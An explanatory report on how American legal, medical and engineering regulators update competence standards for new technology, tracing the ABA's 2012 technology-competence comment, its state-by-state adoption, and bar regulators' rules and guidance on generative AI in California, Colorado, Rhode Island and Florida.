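# How professions update competence standards when a disruptive technology arrives

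## What is a competence standard, and who can change it?

A competence standard is a statement by a profession or its regulator of the knowledge and skill a practitioner must have. Lawyers, doctors and engineers in the United States work under such standards, most of them short and general. For example, NCBELS's *21 NCAC 56 .0701* (2023), a rule of North Carolina's engineering and surveying board, allows engineers to accept an assignment "only when qualified by education or experience" in the field concerned. A rule like this can stay the same for decades, even though what it takes to be qualified changes whenever the tools of the work change.

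Suppose that three people in Raleigh, North Carolina, each start using a new tool in the same month. A lawyer uses an AI program to find court decisions for a brief. A surgeon operates with a robot for the first time. An engineer lets a program choose the steel for a footbridge and then puts her seal on the drawings. All three hold state licences, and none of the licences mentions the tool. Different bodies decide what each of them must now know, and the surgeon's requirements come from several bodies at once.

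### Law

The American Bar Association (ABA), a voluntary national association, writes the profession's common text, the Model Rules of Professional Conduct, and its House of Delegates votes on changes. In February 2026, the delegates approved new wording for the rule on clients who struggle to make reasoned decisions, as the ABA Journal reported in *Model Rules changes aim to help avoid ableism*. But a model rule binds nobody until a state adopts it, and the state's high court or rule-setting body may change the text or decline to adopt it. For example, in 2012 the ABA added a phrase about keeping up with relevant technology to one of its comments, the explanatory paragraphs attached to each rule. *40 States, D.C. and P.R. Have Adopted the Duty of Technology Competence*, a running list on LawSites by the legal journalist Robert Ambrogi, shows that North Carolina adopted the phrase in 2014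 but narrowed it to technology relevant to the lawyer's own practice, so lawyers there are held to the narrower version.

States follow each other's rule changes as well as the ABA's. The July agenda that the Colorado Judicial Branch (2026) published for its conduct-rules committee included separate reports on other states' AI amendments and on proposed changes to the model rules. A court can also start the process. In August 2025 the California Supreme Court sent the State Bar a letter on AI, and a State Bar committee drafted rule changes and took public comment on them until May 2026, according to the State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026). States also enforce the rules. A state bar or disciplinary office investigates complaints, and the court can suspend or disbar lawyers.

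### Medicine

Every state has a statute, usually called a Medical Practice Act, that sets the requirements for practising medicine and empowers a medical board to enforce them. The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), the boards' national association, describes the arrangement in its *Guide to Medical Regulation in the United States*. Licences are not divided by specialty, which matters a great deal for new tools. A psychiatrist and a surgeon hold the same licence, and the licence itself allows either of them to use a surgical robot.

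Other bodies decide the narrower question. Private specialty boards, such as the American Board of Surgery, examine and certify doctors in a field, though a doctor can practise without a certificate (OpenAnesthesia, *Physician Licensure, Board Certification and the National Practitioner Data Bank*). Each hospital decides, through privileging, which procedures a given doctor may perform there. Without that privilege, the surgeon in Raleigh cannot operate at the hospital. Many hospitals seek accreditation from the Joint Commission, a private body. Pope (2018), in a health law reading packet, calls accreditation "legally voluntary, but practically important".

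FSMB does not issue licenses. Its House of Delegates, which FSMB (2022) describes as 70 voting delegates from the state boards, adopts policies that those boards can choose whether to follow. The House adopted a policy on AI in 2024. FSMB has since assigned a new workgroup to draft recommendations or model guidelines, with particular attention to tools that work with little or no physician supervision (*Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup*, 2026). Anything the workgroup produces will be binding only if a state board, and perhaps a legislature, adopts it.

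### Engineering

State boards license engineers, and the boards belong to the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES). The council offers the Model Law as a template for legislatures and the Model Rules as a template for the regulations that a board may write within the powers its legislature has granted. Under NCEES's *Model Law* (2023), engineers must answer for work in their responsible charge, meaning work under their direct control and personal supervision.

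Changing either text is slow by design. The boards vote once a year, in August, and each board has one vote. Any amendment from outside the council's drafting committee goes to that committee first and returns for a vote at the next annual meeting. NCEES's *Motions to Be Presented at the 2026 Annual Meeting* (2026) includes a motion from a task force that, citing recent structural failures, wanted the definition of engineering practice to cover assessing the condition of existing structures. The motion asked only that the drafting committee be told to add this, so the boards could not vote on the wording before 2027. Each state legislature would then have to pass it.

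None of the drafting committee's own 13 proposals to the 2026 meeting mentioned AI. The boards had already taken a quicker but weaker route by adopting a position statement on responsible use of AI at the 2025 meeting, according to NCEES's *2025 annual report* (2026). Engineering societies, such as the National Society of Professional Engineers, also publish codes of ethics, but these apply only to members, and an engineer can be licensed without joining.

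### A country with national regulators

In the United States, a national body drafts standards and fifty-odd jurisdictions decide whether to adopt them. In the United Kingdom, the General Medical Council keeps a single register of doctors and writes the standards for all of them. The current edition of its core guidance, *Good medical practice*, took effect across the country in January 2024 without a second round of adoption. The Solicitors Regulation Authority does much the same for solicitors in England and Wales. A national regulator can therefore update everyone's standards at once, but it loses the chance to see how a rule works in one jurisdiction before others adopt it. In British engineering, by contrast, the law requires no licence for most work, and the register of chartered engineers is voluntary.

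### Six instruments, ranked by force

All these bodies produce similar-looking documents that tell practitioners what they should do, but the consequences of ignoring them vary from one document to another.

| Instrument | Who issues it | What happens to a practitioner who ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | State legislature | The licensing board can take away the licence; some breaches, such as practising without one, are crimes |
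| Rule text | State supreme court for lawyers; licensing board for doctors and engineers | Discipline, from a reprimand to loss of the licence |
| Comment (law only) | Usually the court that adopts the rule | No sanction for the comment alone, but it guides how the regulator reads the rule |
| Advisory opinion | Bar ethics committee, sometimes a licensing board | No direct sanction; a later plea of ignorance becomes harder to believe |
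| Model policy | National federation of regulators | Nothing, until a state adopts it |
| Society statement | Professional association | Nothing happens to the licence; a society may expel a member who breaks its code |

In law the top two rows of the table overlap, because in most states the supreme court regulates lawyers and its rules serve the same purpose as a practice act in medicine. For the second row, FSMB's *About Physician Discipline* lists penalties for doctors ranging from a compulsory course through fines, probation and limits on prescribing to revocation. Practitioners are also bound by rules they have never read. North Carolina's transportation department tells engineers in its ethics training that the conduct rules bind every licensee and that the state presumes they know them (NCDOT, 2026). This presumption does not apply to anything lower in the table.

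Comments cause the most confusion. In the version that the North Dakota Courts publish, a rule that uses "shall" defines conduct for purposes of discipline, whereas comments "do not add obligations to the Rules". *ABA Model Rules Specific Notes* (Spahn, 2022) attributes that wording to the ABA's model text. Raymond writes in *No Comment* that lawyers still widely misunderstand it, and argues that the national ethics examination for new lawyers should stop testing the comments. Raymond found that the comments have grown longer and harder to follow, and that they mix mandatory with advisory language, so a reader can easily mistake guidance for a command. New York adds a complication because the state bar association, a voluntary body, adopted the technology comment there.

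Florida has a binding rule that covers lawyers' use of AI and a proposed advisory opinion on the subject. By signing a pleading there, a lawyer now certifies that they have verified its legal authorities, including any that AI produced, according to the State Bar of Wisconsin's *Florida Adopts AI Pleading Rule*. A lawyer who signs without checking has made a false representation to a court. *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines* (Robert, December 2026) describes a proposed advisory opinion under which AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction, should never take depositions or negotiate claims. If the Florida Bar adopts the opinion, a lawyer who lets an agent negotiate claims would be going against the bar's interpretation of the existing rules, but any charge would still have to rest on the rules themselves.

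A long, detailed document is not necessarily binding. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) run to 96 pages and cover fees, bias and the recording of conversations, but the association has no power over anyone's licence. FSMB's 2014 model policy on telemedicine was also "advisory only", as JD Supra described it at the time. The American Medical Association, the largest doctors' society, adopted several policies on AI at its 2026 annual meeting, according to Fierce Healthcare's *From Medicaid work requirement exemptions to AI safeguards in coverage*, and these carry even less force.

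The ranking describes the force a document has when it is published, but a weak document can gain force when other institutions use it. A hospital can make a professional society's recommendation a condition of clinical privileges, and a court in a negligence case can treat it as evidence of the standard of care, the level of skill the court expects of a reasonable practitioner.

### Three lags

How long an update took depends on which instrument is counted, because a profession usually uses weak ones, such as guidance, first. California's State Bar had practical guidance on generative AI, software that produces new text or images on request, in 2023. In *Request for Approval and Publication of Updated 2026 Practical Guidance*, Mohebbi and Brewer proposed a replacement that again explained existing duties, while amendments to the rules were still in draft.

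Guidance, rules and discipline can be tracked separately by measuring how long each takes to appear after a technology enters ordinary practice. Guidance lag is the time to the first official guidance on the technology, rule lag is the time to the first binding requirement, and discipline lag is the time to the first sanction for misusing the technology.

In an invented example, an engineer builds a scanner in March 2004 that detects hidden corrosion in steel. A company puts it on sale in March 2009, and by March 2012 ordinary inspection firms use it. The state board issues a bulletin on its limits in September 2014. In February 2016 the board reprimands an engineer who passed a corroded beam based only on the scanner's reading. A rule requiring training takes effect in January 2018.

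| Starting the clock at | Guidance lag | Discipline lag | Rule lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention, March 2004 | 10 years 6 months | 11 years 11 months | 13 years 10 months |
| First sale, March 2009 | 5 years 6 months | 6 years 11 months | 8 years 10 months |
| Ordinary practice, March 2012 | 2 years 6 months | 3 years 11 months | 5 years 10 months |

The board disciplined the engineer before there was a rule about scanners, which can also happen in real life. It could do so because the general duty to be competent already covered the mistake. The choice of starting date more than doubles the rule lag, but it doesn't change the time between events. The binding rule came three years and four months after the bulletin in every row of the table. When the technology's arrival date is in dispute, the time between events is the safer figure to compare.

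In measuring how long an update takes, we use the date the new text takes effect as the end, because until then a practitioner can ignore it without consequence. Courts often approve a text months earlier. Connecticut, for instance, approved the ABA's technology comment in June 2013, but it took effect in January 2014.

### When does a technology arrive?

No register records the day a tool enters ordinary practice. Adoption is gradual, city firms may be years ahead of country ones, and surveys of use tend to begin only after people have started to worry. With email, the length of the delay before guidance depends heavily on the starting date. Ray Tomlinson sent the first message between networked computers in 1971, and the ABA's ethics committee issued its opinion on unencrypted email in 1999. The delay is 28 years counted from 1971, but only a few years counted from the 1990s, before which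 few lawyers had clients they could email.

In the rest of this report, a technology arrives when it enters ordinary practice, meaning that practitioners outside research centres and pioneering firms are using it on the work of paying clients or patients. Invention is too early a starting point, because a regulator can hardly set competence requirements for a tool that its licensees do not have. First sale is better but still includes the years when only enthusiasts bought the technology. Arrival dates defined by ordinary practice are often uncertain by a year or two. They are also biased, because historians of a technology tend to date its arrival by the first scandal, which makes regulators appear to have responded faster than they did. A gap of a few months between two professions' lags therefore means very little.

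## How long did it take lawyers to adopt a duty to understand technology?

The ABA wrote a duty to understand technology into its Model Rules in August 2012, when it added nine words to a comment on competence. Each state then had to adopt the change separately. Half had done so by September 2016, about four years later, and ten still had not in the spring of 2026.

### Before the duty had a name

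Before 2012, regulators dealt with new tools by applying older duties to them. Email raised the question of whether lawyers who sent client secrets in unencrypted messages were failing to protect them. Arizona's ethics committee published an opinion on this in April 1997, and other states' committees also took up the subject. On 10 March 1999, the ABA's committee concluded in Formal Opinion 99-413 that lawyers could use unencrypted email because users can reasonably expect privacy, much as they can with the post or a landline call. Colorado Legal Ethics (2017), a blog, puts the ABA's opinion near the end of a long line of opinions and finds it significant mainly because the ABA also writes the Model Rules. Arizona lawyers therefore waited about two years less for guidance on email than the ABA's date suggests.

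Courts also addressed one tool at a time. *The Fate of Comment 8* (Rosenof, 2022) gives several examples. A Florida appeals court observed in 2009 that lawyers were by then expected to do legal research by computer. In 2010, the Missouri Supreme Court required lawyers to make reasonable efforts to look up selected jurors' past lawsuits in the state's online case system before trial. Neither ruling established a general duty to keep up with new tools.

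### Three years of drafting

ABA president Carolyn Lamm created the Commission on Ethics 20/20 in 2009 to study how technology and globalization affected the profession. Some observers hoped for revolutionary changes and others feared them, according to ABA Journal's *Come the Evolution*, but the commission mostly fine-tuned existing principles. Its discussions of technology centred on the safety of client data. Johnson (2020), in *Navigating Technology Competence in Transactional Practice*, found that the minutes of an October 2010 meeting contained much more about confidentiality and storage than about tools to help lawyers work faster.

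The commission's May 2011 draft of the comment did not mention technology. In September 2011, the commission proposed that lawyers keep up with "the benefits and risks associated with technology" and invited responses. Some lawyers objected that they could not meet this standard, or should not have to. Others called it unnecessary because the commission had not indicated how much a lawyer needed to know.

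The ABA added the word "relevant" before "technology" in the final text, so Rosenof is not quite right that it adopted the September wording verbatim despite these objections. Johnson dates the addition to between February and August 2012. It looks like a concession to the objectors, but neither the minutes nor the commission's overview explains it.

The House of Delegates approved the change on 6 August 2012, according to *Facing 21st Century Realities* (Maute, 2014). The ABA Journal summed up the news as "Lawyers can't be Luddites" in *Lawyers Have Duty to Stay Current on Technology's Risks and Benefits*.

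In the same vote, the delegates put a related duty into the text of a rule. Under the new Rule 1.6(c), a lawyer "shall make reasonable efforts" to prevent unauthorized access to client information. Johnson found no explanation in the commission's work for why the duty to understand technology went into a comment instead. She guesses that the commission thought the competence rule already contained the duty, which would make a comment the natural place to spell it out.

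### What "should keep abreast" requires

Under Comment 8, a lawyer who wants to maintain the necessary knowledge and skill "should keep abreast of changes in the law and its practice ...". The phrase beginning with "including" dates from 2012, and grammatically it makes technology just one example of the changes a lawyer should follow. The comment uses "should", whereas the rule itself uses "shall".

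The duty requires lawyers to know about technology, but not to use it. For example, under the comment, a lawyer who writes wills in 2013 and emails the drafts to her clients should know that a word-processing file can carry hidden traces of earlier edits, and that a thief who takes an unencrypted laptop can read every file on it. She does not have to buy software that assembles wills automatically. But the clause covers benefits as well as risks, so she should probably know that such software exists and roughly what it could do for her clients.

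Perlman was the commission's chief reporter, so his paper *The Twenty-First Century Lawyer's Evolving Ethical Duty of Competence* is the closest thing to an authoritative reading of the wording. He writes that the commission made it vague on purpose because nobody could predict which skills lawyers would need decades later. In 2014, he thought competent lawyers needed to understand strong passwords, encryption and multifactor authentication. He thought litigators also had to understand electronic discovery (the exchange of emails and other digital records between the parties to a lawsuit) or work with someone who did. Lawyers had no ethical duty, "at least not yet", to use tools such as automated document assembly and the statistical forecasting of case outcomes. In 2026, Rhode Island's highest court read similar wording in much the same way, in guidelines that leave the choice of tools to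 the lawyer.

Johnson points out that nobody has settled whether the technology must be relevant to the lawyer's own practice, the firm, the client or the industry. A lawyer who negotiates company sales could read the comment as covering only email and word processing, or as covering every program her clients use. Laurel Terry, a law professor whose work Johnson discusses, considers the open wording the comment's main strength, because the duty covers new tools without another ABA vote. The nine words did apply to generative AI as soon as lawyers began using it, with no amendment, but they gave those lawyers very little idea of what to do.

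### Counting the states

Ambrogi's list on LawSites includes 40 states and gives dates for 39 of them. The table below counts states by approval date and by effective date. If the list gives only one date for a state, that date is used in both columns. The exception is Arizona, whose version took effect on 1 January 2015 and is counted as approved in 2014.

| End of year | States that had approved the comment | States where it was in force |
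|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 4 | 3 |
| 2014 | 11 | 9 |
| 2015 | 21 | 17 |
| 2016 | 26 | 24 |
| 2017 | 32 | 30 |
| 2018 | 34 | 34 |
| 2019 | 37 | 36 |
| 2021 | 39 | 38 |

Delaware was the first state to approve the comment, in January 2013, five months after the ABA's vote. Approvals peaked at ten in 2015 and then slowed. Half the states had approved it by 19 September 2016, when Oklahoma became the 25th, four years and six weeks after the vote. Counting only versions in force, the total reached 25 on 1 January 2017, when Florida's and Wisconsin's took effect, a little under four years and five months after the vote.

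The list gives no date for Montana, the fortieth state. An older page on LawNext, Ambrogi's news site, did not include Montana in March 2018, but that shows only that he did not yet know of a change there. If Montana adopted the comment early enough, the number of states with it in force reached 25 in September 2016, three and a half months sooner than otherwise. That difference is small compared with a lag of more than four years.

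The older page also shows that some states acted quietly. Colorado approved its version in April 2016, but Ambrogi did not add the state until late December, after he had already counted Florida as the 25th. He added Indiana more than seven months after its court approved the change. Ambrogi was looking for these changes, so many lawyers in Colorado and Indiana presumably learned of them later than he did, if at all.

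A harder problem is that the comment has less standing in some states than in others. Johnson found that Minnesota, New Hampshire, New York and Wisconsin publish the comments to their rules without endorsing or adopting them. Louisiana has not adopted the comments, and Montana appears not to have either. Without those six, the 25th state is Missouri, where the comment took effect in September 2017, just over five years after the ABA's vote. That figure suits a study of what courts have formally accepted, while the figure that includes the six states, four years and five months, is better for a study of what lawyers could read in their own state's rulebook.

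Massachusetts Bar Association's *With New ABA Ethics Rule, There's No More Hiding from Technology*, published two months after the 2012 vote, included a prediction that most states would adopt the change. That prediction was correct. Ambrogi (2022), in *Another State Adopts Duty of Technology Competence for Lawyers*, put the total at 40 states in March 2022. No other state joined for the next four years.

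### States that changed the words

Most states copied the ABA's sentence exactly. Indiana used nearly the same phrase as North Carolina, so both states answer the question the ABA left open by referring to the lawyer's own practice. Colorado's original version mentioned changes in communications and other relevant technologies, and the state reworded it in 2026 in a set of amendments on AI. West Virginia replaced "should" with "must", and Florida added that competence may require hiring a nonlawyer adviser who knows the technology.

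New York's version dates from March 2015 and covers the benefits and risks of "technology the lawyer uses to provide services to clients", along with technology for storing or sending confidential information. A New York lawyer who uses almost no technology therefore has almost nothing to keep up with, whereas the ABA's wording could cover a tool that the lawyer has never tried but that would help her clients. New York's courts had by then gone further on electronic discovery. Perlman cites a binding rule of procedure that requires lawyers in cases likely to involve it to know enough about their clients' systems to discuss the issues competently at the first conference.

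California issued an advisory opinion well before it adopted a comment. The State Bar's Formal Opinion 2015-193 concluded that a litigator must be competent in electronic discovery or work with someone who is. It quoted the ABA's comment, which California did not adopt until March 2021. According to Perlman, a 2014 draft warned that an otherwise very experienced lawyer might not be competent to handle some cases involving electronic records. The opinion came about three years after the ABA's vote, and the comment about eight and a half years after it. The comment probably changed little for California litigators, who had been on notice since 2015.

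The District of Columbia had the longest adoption process. Its bar recommended a change in 2020, and the Court of Appeals approved it on 7 April 2025. The change amended the comment on thoroughness and left the sentence about keeping abreast as it was. Competent handling of a matter in the District now includes use of "methods, procedures, and technology meeting the standards of competent practitioners". As LawNext observed, this makes technology part of handling a particular matter. It also comes closer to a duty to use technology, because the measure is what competent lawyers do. A lawyer who understands electronic filing and still files on paper meets the ABA's wording, at least read literally, but could easily fall short of the District's. The bar's report listed cloud computing, electronic discovery and electronic filing as the intended subjects.

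Puerto Rico went furthest by making the duty a separate rule. LawNext's *Puerto Rico Adopts Duty of Technology Competence* (2025) quotes Rule 1.19, which requires lawyers to "acquire the necessary skills and maintain a reasonable knowledge" of developments that may affect their work. Comments to the rule add details the ABA left out, including a list of the tools covered, from research platforms to AI, and examples of a lack of diligence, such as failing to check an electronic notification or filing documents without validating what a tool produced. Ambrogi prefers this approach because it is less vague and a separate rule makes the duty more than an afterthought. The rule took effect on 1 January 2026, more than thirteen years after the ABA's vote.

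### New Jersey's refusal

Nine states were missing from both Ambrogi's May 2026 list and the orders that followed in June: Alabama, Georgia, Maine, Maryland, Mississippi, Nevada, New Jersey, Oregon and South Dakota. The group has barely changed in years. When the total stood at 38, Thomson Reuters' *Technological Competence* listed the same nine as holdouts, along with Hawaii and Rhode Island. Hawaii approved the comment in 2021. The Rhode Island Supreme Court's *In re Amendments to Article V, Rule 1.1* (2026) approved it on 17 June 2026, replacing "relevant technology" with "existing and developing technology".

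A state on this list does not necessarily object to the duty. A court that never takes up a proposal gives no reasons for not adopting it. Maute expected Mississippi's bar and supreme court to have little difficulty with the ABA's changes, but the state has still not adopted the comment.

New Jersey's Supreme Court issued preliminary guidelines on AI in January 2024, and further questions followed about what lawyers needed to know. That November, the court sought public comment on two measures recommended by a committee it had appointed. New Jersey Courts' *Attorney Responsibilities as to Cybersecurity & Emerging Technologies* (2024) describes the measures as a required course credit in technology and a comment closely following the ABA's, proposed especially with cybersecurity in mind.

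The New Jersey State Bar Association supported the credit but opposed the comment. In *NJSBA Comments on Technology and Cybersecurity Proposal* (2024), its president, William Mergner, called the comment's wording "vague and unnecessary". He expected regulators to apply it inconsistently and expose lawyers who had acted in good faith to discipline. He also argued that the existing rule was enough, as it was for every other aspect of competence.

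Mergner's remaining objection applied only to New Jersey. The state's competence rule had no comments, so a lone comment on technology would have made technology look more important than any other part of competence. In the ABA's version, the clause sits in the middle of the eighth comment. I think this is his best point, and it explains why a sentence that passed easily elsewhere might look like a bigger step in New Jersey.

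New Jersey Courts' *Attorney Responsibilities as to Cybersecurity & Emerging Technologies* (2025) announced the court's decision on 2 April 2025. The court approved the credit and declined the comment, in line with the bar's position on both, but gave no reasons. Ambrogi asked for an explanation and had received none when LawNext's *N.J. Supreme Court Adopts Tech CLE Requirement* (2025) appeared. He described New Jersey as the first state to consider the duty and reject it. The bar's letter is the best available clue to the court's reasons, though the court may have had others.

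Mergner argues both that the existing rule already covers technology and that a comment spelling this out could expose lawyers to new discipline. These arguments are hard to reconcile, because a comment that only restates the rule should not create new grounds for discipline. He could answer that a vague restatement gives a regulator more room to misapply the rule, but that is an objection to the wording, and New Jersey could have written something more precise, as Puerto Rico did two months later.

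### Did naming the duty change anything?

The main argument that the comment did not create a new duty comes from the commission itself, which described the duty as already implicit in the competence rule and said the comment made it explicit. Earlier discipline supports that account. Rosenof recounts that in 2008 the Kansas Supreme Court suspended a lawyer for three months after he filed a bankruptcy case on paper in a court that required electronic filing. The court relied on the ordinary competence rule, and Kansas did not adopt the technology comment until 2014. Perlman describes a Massachusetts lawyer who received a public reprimand in October 2013, almost two years before the comment took effect there, after failing to stop a client from destroying electronic evidence. The disciplinary board found that he had taken on a matter he was not competent to handle.

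Rosenof concludes that the ABA should delete the clause and that states should instead require technology courses. She worries, among other things, that under the comment it might be unethical for a lawyer to question potential jurors in person while rivals use AI to profile them. This seems overstated, because a lawyer who has to know about a tool can still decide not to use it. Her broader complaint, that the text gives no way to tell when a lawyer has fallen short, is harder to answer.

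People who worked on the change saw it as more than a restatement. Michael Downey, a member of the commission's technology group, told the Wisconsin Law Journal (2013) that it was "one of the biggest changes". ABA Journal's *Test, teach lawyers tech skills, speakers at Techshow say* reports that Perlman said much the same and pointed out that the Model Rules had never before contained the word "technology". Both men's involvement limits how much weight their enthusiasm deserves.

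How other regulators used the comment is better evidence. California's ethics committee quoted it six years before the state adopted it, and Puerto Rico's drafters started from the ABA's version and changed it. The comment gave committees a text to cite, which they had lacked when they worked out the rules on email one opinion at a time.

It is much less clear whether the duty changed what lawyers do. Perlman reports that Casey Flaherty, a lawyer at Kia Motors America, tested the company's outside law firms on ordinary software such as word processors and spreadsheets. Tasks that should have taken an hour took five on average. The tests began around the time the first states were adopting the comment, so they show how much lawyers had to learn. *The Ethical Obligation of Technology Competency* (2023) still describes a gap between the duty and practice a decade after the ABA's vote.

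Johnson wrote in 2020 that it was still unclear whether the comment had made lawyers more skilled. A fair test would have been possible because some states adopted the comment and others did not. Delaware has had it since March 2013, and Georgia has never had it. Researchers could have asked lawyers in both states the same questions about encryption or hidden file data, before and after that date, to see whether the Delaware lawyers learned any faster.

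## How have bar regulators responded to generative AI?

Bar regulators published their first advice on generative AI about a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Amendments to the conduct rules took more than three years, and those approved by courts in Colorado and Rhode Island in 2026 changed only comments and introductory paragraphs. The strictest requirements come from a California statute that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The State Bar of California is still consulting on its own amendments.

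| Date | Measure | Legal force | Months after ChatGPT's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | California State Bar's practical guidance | Advice | 12 |
| January 2024 | Florida Bar's Opinion 24-1 | Advisory opinion | 14 |
| July 2024 | ABA's Formal Opinion 512 | Advisory opinion | 20 |
| 8 January 2026 | Colorado's amendments | Introductory paragraph and comments | 37 |
| 17 June 2026 | Rhode Island's order | Comment, with advisory guidelines | 43 |
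| 31 October 2026 | New York State Bar Association's guidelines | Advice | 47 |
| 1 January 2027 | California's Senate Bill 574 | Statute | 49 |

Counting from ChatGPT's release slightly overstates the delay, because the tool took some months to reach ordinary practice. Counting from March 2023, when lawyers filed a brief citing invented court decisions in the New York case *Mata v. Avianca*, shortens each delay by three months. By either count, the first guidance on generative AI came faster than the first guidance on email.

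### Advice built on existing duties

The State Bar of California's November 2023 guidance was not binding, as LawSites (2026) points out, and the bar treated it as a living document. It reviewed duties lawyers already had. According to the copy in *Generative AI Practical Guidance* (2025), a lawyer should read a product's terms of use and make sure that the provider will not share confidential information or use it to train its product. The guidance also warned that the output could be false or biased.

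Florida's Opinion 24-1, issued in January 2024, allowed lawyers to use generative AI if they protected client information, checked the accuracy of the work, billed honestly and followed the advertising rules. In July 2024, the ABA's ethics committee concluded in Formal Opinion 512 that lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what a tool can and cannot do, though they need not become experts, and that the amount of checking required depends on the tool and the task. The committee also concluded that a standard clause in an engagement letter does not provide sufficient consent to enter a client's confidential information into a program that learns from it.

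None of these documents created a new ground for discipline, but regulators may not have needed one. In November 2023, Colorado's disciplinary judge ruled in a case about citations invented by AI, more than two years before the state amended its rules.

### Colorado's reminder

After courts started finding invented cases in filings in 2023, the Colorado Supreme Court directed its Standing Committee on the Rules of Professional Conduct to consider how the rules should deal with lawyers' use and misuse of AI. The committee gave the drafting to a subcommittee. *The 2026 AI-Related Amendments to the Colorado Rules of Professional Conduct* (Colorado Lawyer, 2026) gives the fullest history. It was written by Julia Martinez, who chaired the subcommittee, Lino Lipinsky de Orlov, who chairs the committee, and Maria Berkenkotter, who sits on the court. They know the reasoning firsthand, but they are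 assessing their own work when they describe its benefits.

The subcommittee worked from four principles:

- The rules apply whatever technology a lawyer uses.
- AI has spread so quickly that lawyers need a reminder of this.
- AI tools matter for access to justice, since they could help people who cannot afford a lawyer.
- The wording should not need another amendment each time the technology changes.

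These principles left little room for new duties. If the rules already cover AI, amending them can do little more than make that explicit, and rules meant to last cannot go into detail about checking a chatbot's work. The subcommittee still reviewed every rule, studied the available tools and brought the committee several versions of its recommendations over months. The committee settled on three changes. After public comment and a hearing, the court approved them on 8 January 2026, effective immediately.

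The most prominent change in the Colorado Supreme Court's *Rule Change 2026(02)* (2026) is a new paragraph, 20A, in the Scope section, which explains how to read the rules. The paragraph states that technology, including AI, has a growing role in practice but does not diminish lawyers' responsibilities. It also warns that a lawyer who uses technology "directly or indirectly" in legal services "may be subject to discipline for a resulting violation of these Rules". Colorado Lawyer prints a milder version, "may be held accountable", which may come from an earlier draft, but the order is the official text. The paragraph creates no new offence, since a lawyer must still break one of the existing rules to be disciplined.

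Comment 8, on keeping up to date, now follows the ABA's wording and still does not mention AI. The court also removed a cross-reference to two comments on confidentiality.

The new Comment 9 explicitly mentions AI and lists ten rules that a lawyer's use of technology can involve, including those on fees, confidentiality, candour toward courts, supervision and bias. It ends, "Reliance on technology does not diminish the lawyer's duty to exercise independent judgment."

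Suppose a Denver lawyer uses an AI program to draft a contract in forty minutes instead of four hours. Comment 9 refers her to the rule on fees if she is considering billing for four hours, to the rule on confidentiality before she pastes in the client's term sheet, and to the rule on nonlawyer assistance if her paralegal ran the program. The comment gives no guidance on how closely she should check the draft, and the order marks the text of the competence rule as unchanged.

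*Colorado Lawyer* describes Colorado as the first jurisdiction in the country to adopt AI-specific amendments to its ethics rules. But Puerto Rico's separate rule on technology took effect a week earlier, and its comments named AI among the tools covered. The claim holds if "AI-specific" means amendments that a court adopted because of AI.

The court left the practical detail to a Legal Technology Advisory Committee, which it created in September 2025 to write guidance on AI for lawyers, paraprofessionals, judges and the public. The chief justice asked for a first draft by 1 October 2026. Leaving the detail to guidance fits the subcommittee's fourth principle, because guidance is easier to revise than a comment.

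### Rhode Island's order in two parts

On 17 June 2026, Rhode Island's Supreme Court issued an order that amended the comment on keeping up to date and adopted interim guidelines on generative AI. The amended comment does not mention AI. The guidelines, one set for lawyers and one for judges, neither amend the conduct rules "nor carry the force of law". The Colorado Judicial Branch reproduced the order in full in its committee's agenda the following month.

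The lawyers' guidelines are much more specific than anything in Colorado's amendments:

- A lawyer must tell the client about the use of generative AI if the client asks, or if the lawyer enters client information into the system.
- A lawyer who finishes a two-hour task in one hour with AI may bill one hour.
- Time spent learning a tool is not billable, unless the client asked for that tool.
- When a firm screens off a lawyer who has a conflict of interest, the screen has to cover the firm's AI tools too.
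- A lawyer who finds a false citation in an opponent's brief may have to report it, and a single one can be enough.

Much of the guidance uses "must", even though the document is advisory. The guidelines also come from the court with the final say over lawyer discipline in Rhode Island, so a lawyer there would be rash to treat them as optional.

The court's guidelines do not currently require lawyers to use generative AI, but they suggest that it may follow a similar path to email, which went from a novelty to something nearly everyone used and changed what clients could expect of a competent lawyer. If it does, a lawyer who refuses to use generative AI could one day fall short of the standard even if the comment stays the same.

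### Six comments in California

California's revision also began with its highest court. On 22 August 2025 the court's executive officer sent the State Bar a letter, which Mohebbi and Brewer attached to their report. The officer directed the bar to consider moving the principles of the 2023 guidance into the comments to the conduct rules, so that lawyers across the state would know about them, and also asked it to consider AI agents.

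The California bar's conduct committee, COPRAC, reconvened its AI working group, brought in outside experts and watched live demonstrations of AI agents. On 13 March 2026 it approved new wording for the comments to six rules and opened it to public consultation until 4 May. It revised the wording for three of the six in June and consulted again until 6 August.

| Rule | March 2026 draft | June 2026 draft |
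|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Competence | Review and verify any AI output used for a client | Exercise judgment over all use of AI; verify cited authorities |
| 1.4 Communication | Inform the client if AI brings significant risk or materially affects the work | Keep evaluating what to tell the client about AI |
| 1.6 Confidentiality | Entering client information counts as revealing it if there is a "material" risk of misuse | The same, but the risk must be "substantial", with factors for judging it |
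| 3.3 Candour to courts | Verify that cited authorities exist and that the filing represents them accurately | No change |
| 5.1 Managers | Make reasonable efforts to set firm policies on AI | No change |
| 5.3 Nonlawyer assistants | Instruct and supervise assistants in using AI | No change |

The competence comment changed the most. Under the March text in the State Bar of California's *Proposed Amended Rules* (2026), a lawyer "must independently review, verify, and exercise professional judgment regarding any output" used in representing a client. LawSites noted that this made no exception for routine or low-stakes work. A Daily Journal article, *California's proposed AI ethics rules have a blind spot for agentic AI*, objected that a strict reading would deprive lawyers of the efficiency that makes agents worth using. Its author works for a company that sells legal technology and so has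 an interest, but the objection is sound. If a Sacramento lawyer has a program sort 30,000 emails and pick out the 900 that bear on a lawsuit, the program's exclusion of the other 29,100 is also an output, and a lawyer who had to verify it independently might have to read them all.

The June text of the State Bar of California's *Proposed Amended Rules of Professional Conduct* (2026) would require a lawyer who uses AI to exercise professional judgment "over all aspects of that use", including what she enters into the tool. If she uses it to sort emails, she could meet this requirement by testing a sample of those it discarded. The duty to verify now applies to citations, so she must check that any case she cites to a client or an opponent exists and is cited accurately. The rule on candour covers what she cites to a court.

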